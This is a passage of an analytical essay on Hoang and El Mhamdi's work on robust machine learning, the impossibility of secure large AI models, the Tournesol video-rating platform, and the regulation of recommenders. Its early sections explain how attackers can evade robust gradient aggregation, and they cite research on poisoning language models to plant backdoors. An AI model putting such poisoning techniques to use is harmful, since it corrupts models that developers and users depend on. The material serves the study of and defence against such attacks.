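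El Mhamdi and his colleagues later found a weakness in this approach. If two honest gradients differ by only 0.01 on each of a million parameters, the distance between them is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. An attacker can therefore match an honest gradient on every parameter but one, differ by 10 on that one, and look no more suspicious than an honest participant. Training may still converge, but to a worse model chosen by the attacker. Their improved method also takes the median of each parameter, and needs three quarters of the participants to be honest. EcoCloud's article on this research, *Vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2019), quotes the remark that "Computationally, it's way easier to be the poisoner."

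Honest disagreement makes the problem harder. Krum's proof assumes that honest computers draw their data from the same source, so their gradients differ only by chance. But viewers of a video site want different things. If six honest people send 1 and five send −1, the median is 1. If two attackers also send −1, the median becomes −1. The attackers are only two of the thirteen, and they look exactly like the five honest people who sent −1.

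On some subjects, there may be no honest majority. El Mhamdi's example was vaccination, where opponents make many videos and people who think vaccines are safe rarely make any. He suggested giving more weight to recognised experts on such subjects, as the American drug regulator relies on specialists rather than a popular vote. That would protect the paediatrician's video, but somebody would have to choose the experts.

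### Can large models be made safe?

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022), which Hoang co-wrote, makes disagreement central to a much broader argument. It concludes that no large model can be both highly accurate and secure. "Secure" here covers privacy and resistance to poisoning, the planting of harmful material in the training data. The argument applies to sophisticated recommenders as well as language models.

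It assumes that the model learns from largely unchecked material produced by users, and that its accuracy depends on memorising this material in a vast number of parameters. It also assumes that honest users differ greatly from one another, and that some users are malicious but the developer can't tell which. The first assumption rests on the amount of text involved. English Wikipedia had about four billion words, while a billion people typing 300 words a day would produce about a million billion words in a decade. Half the training data of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, came from social media conversations.

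The proof compares two situations that look identical to the algorithm. Nine of ten users report −1, one reports 1, and one of the ten is malicious. If the malicious user is the one who reported 1, the honest average is −1. If the malicious user is among the nine, the honest average is about −0.78. The algorithm receives the same ten numbers either way, so whatever it outputs is wrong by at least 0.11 in one of the two cases. In general, the worst-case error is at least *f*Δ/(*N* − *f*), where *N* is the number of users, *f* the number of malicious ones and Δ the furthest that a user's values can lie from the centre. No algorithm can remove this error, and it grows the more users' values can differ.

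El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that, for a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, no method can guarantee a squared error below a million. That error is small relative to the range of users' values. The calculation lets those values lie up to a million units from the centre, so an error of a thousand units (the square root of a million) is one part in a thousand, the same as the share of malicious users. Spread evenly across the parameters, it would shift each one by 0.001. An attacker who concentrated it on a few parameters could do more harm, but the theorem does not show that the resulting model would be dangerous.

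A similar theorem covers privacy. If the finished model must be almost the same whether or not it learned from any one person's data, then high accuracy requires far more users than parameters, so a model with trillions of parameters would need more users than there are people on Earth.

According to the paper, training can still be secure when most users are honest, their data follow the same pattern and each user supplies enough data. The theorems concern averages, and extending them to real models is less certain. The proof that poisoned data can do as much damage as false gradients covers simple statistical models such as linear regression, but large AI models are neural networks.

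Later research on attacks has addressed this gap. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), which continues the work on Krum, cites a 2025 paper by Wassim Bouaziz, Nicolas Usunier and El Mhamdi on turning gradient attacks into powerful data poisoning. It also cites a 2026 paper by the same three and Mathurin Videau on using indirect poisoning to plant backdoors in language models during their initial training. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Such attacks make the threat more concrete, but an attack that beats one training method doesn't prove that every defence must fail.

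Defenders can also challenge the assumption that nobody checks the data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training, and audit the finished model for secret loyalties. The record would make it hard for an insider to slip in extra data. But it wouldn't by itself expose a poisoned web page collected in the ordinary way, so the company would still need to filter its data.

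El-Mhamdi and colleagues also want better checks on who supplies data, but they doubt that testing a finished model is enough. They note that 15 per cent of each day's Google searches are new, so no tester can try everything in advance. They cite a study in which YouTube searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos while "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones. An auditor who tried only the first phrase would have passed the system. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' theorems justify distrusting anyone who promises perfect security for a model trained on unvetted and disputed data. But a decision about releasing a model depends on how much harm the remaining risk will cause, which the theorems don't establish.

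### Whose values?

Some critics would say that the project fails earlier, because a computer can't calculate values. Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, gives them some support. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Hoang accepts this and replies that designers should settle for a method that meets most of them. He and El Mhamdi also reply with the deadline argument, that a recommender that maximises watch time already ranks outcomes, whether or not anyone calls it ethics. This is a good answer to people who would rather avoid the question, but it doesn't show that any particular method is legitimate.

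Paternalism is the harder objection. In his 2020 forum post *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause*, Hoang suggests that an aligned recommender could encourage exercise and healthy cooking, recommend effective charities, interest people in meat substitutes, steer young biologists towards research on them, and "nudge people towards longer-term perspectives". Many viewers share some of these aims, but the list as a whole looks much like the priorities of an effective altruist.

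The idea of volition offers a partial defence. A recommender that shows workout videos to someone who wants to exercise more helps that person follow their own plan. Viewers also have no neutral feed to go back to, since today's recommenders already encourage habits that nobody voted for. But the book goes further and endorses "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Hoang admits that our "better selves" may want things we now find repellent, and he asks how an algorithm could get us to accept their view.

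The defence fails at that point because viewers can confirm that they want to exercise more, but they can't check a claim about what a wiser version of themselves would want. Whoever runs the algorithm could use such a claim to justify almost anything. The objection is much weaker if the recommender follows only goals that people have stated and lets them change their minds.

### The cost of opposing AI

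The book argues that opposing AI progress is morally wrong because AI could bring benefits in healthcare, energy, research and activism. Hoang's examples include spotting illness from a phone picture, finding poor areas in satellite images and detecting signs of depression in social media data. If such tools would save lives, delaying them would mean that people die who could have been saved. The book adds that financial and political incentives make a large slowdown unlikely anyway, so effort is better spent on making the most influential systems beneficial.

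This argument leaves out the deaths that haste might cause and includes only those that delay would cause. It also applies better to some systems than others, because a video recommender needs to learn from millions of anonymous strangers and a tool that finds tumours in scans doesn't.

By the time of the impossibility paper, both men had moved towards restraint. With their co-authors, they called for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment of models trained mostly on varied, user-generated data, and asked regulators to presume that large models break the law until their developers prove otherwise. This is compatible with their earlier position if the moratorium covers only deployment and research on safer systems continues. But the book had argued that competition between companies makes strict limits unrealistic, and the paper doesn't explain why a moratorium would be more realistic.

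## Tournesol and the question of who should govern recommendations

Hoang and El Mhamdi argued in their book that every recommender ranks outcomes, which raises the question of whose ranking it should follow. Hoang's practical answer is Tournesol (French for "sunflower"), a platform for comparing YouTube videos. By his account in VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, he and a few friends spent a year building it in their spare time, and in April 2021 they founded a non-profit association to support it.

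In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) argued that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, because anyone who plants enough of the data can steer the algorithm. They therefore wanted to collect a large, secure database of human judgments before trying to build a better recommender. But Tournesol's contributors are also strangers on the internet, so much of its design limits what any one of them can do.

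### From two videos to a public score

A Tournesol contributor chooses two videos and moves a slider towards the one they think should be recommended more widely. The slider runs from 0, if the left video is far better, to 100, if the right one is. YouTube surveys viewers on what they thought of a video, whereas Tournesol asks contributors what other people ought to see, so someone who enjoyed a celebrity quarrel more than a lecture can still vote for the lecture. Contributors can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, including "reliable and not misleading", "important and actionable" and "entertaining and relaxing", and say how confident they are.

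Hoang and colleagues preferred comparisons to star ratings because people use rating scales differently. Strict mathematicians might give a rigorous video a lower mark for reliability than a lenient audience gives a sloppy one. Tournesol also records how long contributors take and how they move the slider, which researchers hope to use to tell considered judgments from impulsive ones. That would help separate volitions from preferences, but in 2021 it was still only a research plan.

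The software infers each contributor's score for each video from these comparisons, using the kind of model described earlier. Its designers acknowledged a flaw in the first version, which treated a slider left exactly in the middle as no answer, although the contributor probably meant that the two videos were equally good. Tournesol had adopted a more general model by late 2022.

In 2021, Tournesol guarded against fake accounts by letting only contributors with an email address at a trusted domain influence the public scores. The team kept the list of domains by hand, and it included epfl.ch, who.int and rsf.org (Reporters Without Borders). People with a Gmail address could compare videos and get personal scores, but their comparisons didn't count towards the public ones. Hoang and colleagues conceded that this rule shut out most potential contributors and still couldn't guarantee that every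 account was genuine. The 2022 version also lets trusted contributors vouch for others, and an algorithm uses these vouches to set each account's voting power.

The software then has to put different people's scores on one scale. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, give an example with four videos. One voter scores the first three −3, −2 and 0. Another scores the last three 0, 4 and 6. Both scored the second and third videos, which are 2 points apart for the first voter and 4 points apart for the second. Halving the second voter's scores and subtracting 2 gives −2, 0 and 1. The two voters now agree on the videos they share, and the four videos score −3, −2, 0 and 1 on a single scale.

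Their algorithm, Mehestan, makes this kind of adjustment across all pairs of voters who have enough videos in common, and Tournesol uses an adapted version. Allouah and colleagues also proved that simpler methods, which rescale each voter's scores without using anyone else's, can fail to recover a ranking that all the voters agree on.

### The regularised median

The last step combines the rescaled scores for each video. If voters give a video the scores x₁, x₂ and so on, its public score is the number z that minimises

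z²/(2L) + Σ|z − xᵢ|

where Σ means adding up over all the voters. The first term pulls z towards zero, and pulls harder the further away z is. In the second term, each voter pulls z towards their own score with the same force, however extreme that score is. L is the furthest that one voter can move the result.

With L = 1, a single voter who gives a video 1,000 raises its score only to 1. Three voters who each give 10 produce a score of 3. If a hostile fourth voter gives −1,000, it cancels one of those votes and the score falls to 2. The average of the four votes would be −242.5. An ordinary median would stay at 10 despite the hostile vote, but it would give the video with a single vote a score of 1,000, so an attacker could set the score of any video that nobody else had rated.

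The protection distorts scores when few people vote, because the score then depends on the number of voters as well as their opinions. Three enthusiasts who each give a video 10 produce a score of 3, and so do ten lukewarm viewers who each give it 3. The first video needs ten enthusiasts to reach 10, or a hundred if L is 0.1. This is a drawback for a project that aims to draw attention to mute news. An excellent video about a neglected disease has few viewers and therefore few voters, so its score stays near zero until more people find it some other way.

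A larger L would help that video but would help attackers just as much. With L = 1, ten fake accounts can lift an unrated video to 10. Allouah and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this trade-off. Tournesol's 2021 settings were stricter than L = 1. A full vote could move a score by at most half a point. Contributors had a quarter of a full vote on a video after comparing it with one other, half after three comparisons and three quarters after nine.

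The published test of Mehestan used simulated voters. Allouah and colleagues gave 300 items random "true" scores and had 150 honest voters rate some of them, each on a different scale. Half the voters skipped the best fifth of the items, and the other half skipped the worst fifth. Mehestan recovered the true scores well when voters had rated enough of the same items. When ratings were very sparse, a simpler method did better because Mehestan could compare too few voters.

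In a second experiment, attackers rated every item while honest voters rated about 8 per cent of them. Mehestan performed much better with L set to 0.1 than with no limit on each voter's influence. The attack was crude, since every attacker cast the same random votes. A real campaign would probably concentrate on a few videos. The honest voters also agreed perfectly about the true scores, unlike Tournesol's contributors. The simulation therefore supports the mathematics, but it can't show whether Tournesol recommends good videos.

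### Who votes, and who listens

Tournesol's contributors are a small and unusual group. In the 2021 data, a few people had supplied most of the ratings and the majority had supplied very few. The equal-force rule stops a prolific contributor from dominating any one video's score, but that person can still decide which videos get rated, and unrated videos can't be recommended. Hoang later told VentureBeat that "today's main limitation, by far, is the lack of data". Tournesol still appeals for "a very large panel of citizens" on the page for its Firefox extension, which had 45 reviewers. Anyone can download the comparisons that contributors choose to make public, so outsiders can check how concentrated the voting is.

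Hoang and colleagues expected young, male, technically minded people to be overrepresented, and considered giving underrepresented groups more voting power. VentureBeat points out that people with a cause to promote also have the most reason to sign up. Self-selection weakens Tournesol's answer to the charge of paternalism. A vote is more legitimate than one researcher's list of worthy subjects, but if many of the voters come from that researcher's YouTube audience, they may produce much the same list. Users can at least change the weight of each criterion in their own recommendations.

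Tournesol's team has also considered giving experts more votes on subjects such as vaccination and climate change, as El Mhamdi had suggested. Votes would then no longer be equal, and experts' accounts would become more valuable to hackers. The approach would also be harder to apply to subjects such as nuclear power or school reform, where specialists from different fields disagree. The 2021 paper left the question open.

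Coordinated voting is harder to prevent than fake accounts because the people involved may be real. VentureBeat cites research on Reddit, where a single extra upvote on a comment can lead to further upvotes. Tournesol reduces this effect by hiding other people's votes while a contributor compares videos, but an organiser can still tell followers elsewhere how to vote. If twelve people give a video 10 and five campaigners give it −1,000, its score with L = 1 is 7. Five more campaigners would lower it to 2. The formula gives fifty activists who object to an accurate video as much influence as fifty doctors who object to a misleading one.

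A reader of the forum post *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* proposed a "dispute" button. If many others challenged a rating, it would carry less weight until the person who gave it explained it. Someone from the project replied that the existing algorithms were not final, and suggested asking anyone who claimed the highest level of confidence for a written comment. The button would catch careless ratings, but an organised group could also use it against honest ones.

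Even perfect scores would not change YouTube's recommender. The browser extension adds Tournesol's recommendations to the YouTube home page, with or without a Tournesol account, but only for people who install it. They probably need it least, since they already care about what they watch. Hoang told VentureBeat that convincing large companies to use the scores would be "a huge challenge". Google could treat the scores as one more signal alongside its own surveys and assessors, but it has little commercial reason to let outsiders influence its main product.

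The database could be useful even if YouTube ignores it. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* suggests that alignment researchers could use it to test how well software learns human values from data containing mistakes and attacks. The post also reports that Hoang thought YouTube's algorithm had a high probability of reaching AGI level within about ten years. One reader replied that a company actually trying to build AGI would get there much sooner, and progress since then has supported the reader's view.

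### Hoang's proposals for governance

Tournesol is part of a larger argument about institutions. Hoang and colleagues observe that lawmakers, journalists, teachers and health officials used to decide which messages deserved a wide audience, and that platforms have taken over much of this work. Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, for example, suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021 without waiting for a court. The group wants to give the older institutions tools that can apply their judgments billions of times a minute. It eventually wants to move Tournesol's data and calculations from its own server to contributors' devices, so that no single operator controls them.

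Hoang also wants outside oversight of the platforms. He complained to VentureBeat that their algorithms were "neither audited nor auditable by external entities", and called for a global system of governance that is secure, transparent and fair. He argued that people who never use social media also have a stake in this governance, because what recommenders show to others affects them. He was not satisfied with the measures then under discussion, including a clause on manipulation in the EU's draft AI Act that negotiators had softened, and the Social Media NUDGE Act, a bill to slow the spread of harmful content, which had stalled in the US Congress.

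*La dictature des algorithmes* (Hoang and Fourquet, 2024) took the case to a general audience. Its subtitle translates as "a democratic digital transition is possible". The publisher's description calls the subject the civilisational issue of the century and says that dangerous algorithms have controlled people's attention for a decade. "Control" is too strong a word for the effects that experiments have measured, but the case for democratic oversight doesn't depend on it. A company that chooses what two billion people see has great power over public life, even if each recommendation changes very little.

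Hoang's proposals are less clear about who would have authority over platforms. A worldwide vote of volunteers cannot force a platform to comply as a national parliament can, and governments disagree about what citizens should see. A government could also promote itself through a system that promotes "important" videos. Tournesol's open code and public data would make such interference easier to spot if the platform used the published scores unchanged.

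### What regulators have done

The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, comes closest to the oversight Hoang wanted. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. These platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Every year they must assess the risks their services create, including those from the design of their recommenders, and take steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the European Commission can fine the platforms up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

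In 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok and Meta, partly over designs that might be addictive for young users, and asked YouTube for information about its recommender. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's combination of endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised recommender broke the law. TikTok rejected this finding. Other governments have followed the Commission. In September 2026, Lecourrier.vn's *Ce qu'il faut savoir sur les algorithmes derrière les réseaux sociaux* described recommender algorithms as the new target of Australia's Labor government.

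The European law regulates how companies manage risk but lets them decide what to promote. A feed without profiling might show the newest or most popular videos, which would not help a little-known video about measles. The law's data rules could help Hoang's cause more. They let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. This data could include the records of what was displayed, which are needed to test his claim about mute news.

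### The American lawsuits and the platforms' defence

American pressure has come mainly through the courts, where thousands of families, school districts and states have accused social media companies of harming young people. The companies rely first on Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. In 2023 the Supreme Court heard a case about Islamic State videos on YouTube, but resolved it without deciding whether the law also covers recommendations. Later that year, a federal judge in California let many of the claims about harm to young users proceed, but ruled that Section 230 barred the claim that the companies used algorithms to promote addictive engagement.

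The companies also argue that ranking posts is speech protected by the First Amendment. This argument can undermine their Section 230 defence. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own speech. The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge" to her.

Many plaintiffs have responded by suing over the apps' design instead of their content. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said using their apps since childhood had damaged her mental health. It awarded her $6 million in total. Both companies disputed the verdict. Meta said no single app could explain a teenager's mental health, and Google said YouTube was a streaming platform, not a social media site. By September another trial of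 Meta over young users was under way, according to Lecourrier.vn.

Meta has a point about causes. Troubled teenagers may spend more time online because they are troubled, and the small average effects in experiments on adults don't show what happened to one child. But a small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a minority of heavy users. Google's distinction matters less, since YouTube's recommender and autoplay can keep a child watching no matter what the company calls the service. The companies can also point to parental controls, reminders to take a break and, in YouTube's case, satisfaction surveys that already keep it from pursuing watch time alone.

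These lawsuits can make an addictive design more expensive, but they are poorly suited to addressing mute news. A plaintiff has to show a specific injury, and people rarely know which useful videos they never saw. A law that ordered YouTube to promote videos with high Tournesol scores would also face a constitutional obstacle in the United States. In 2024 the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices when it ranks posts according to its own content standards. The Court left open whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, so a recommender that only maximised engagement might be easier to regulate than one with editorial aims.
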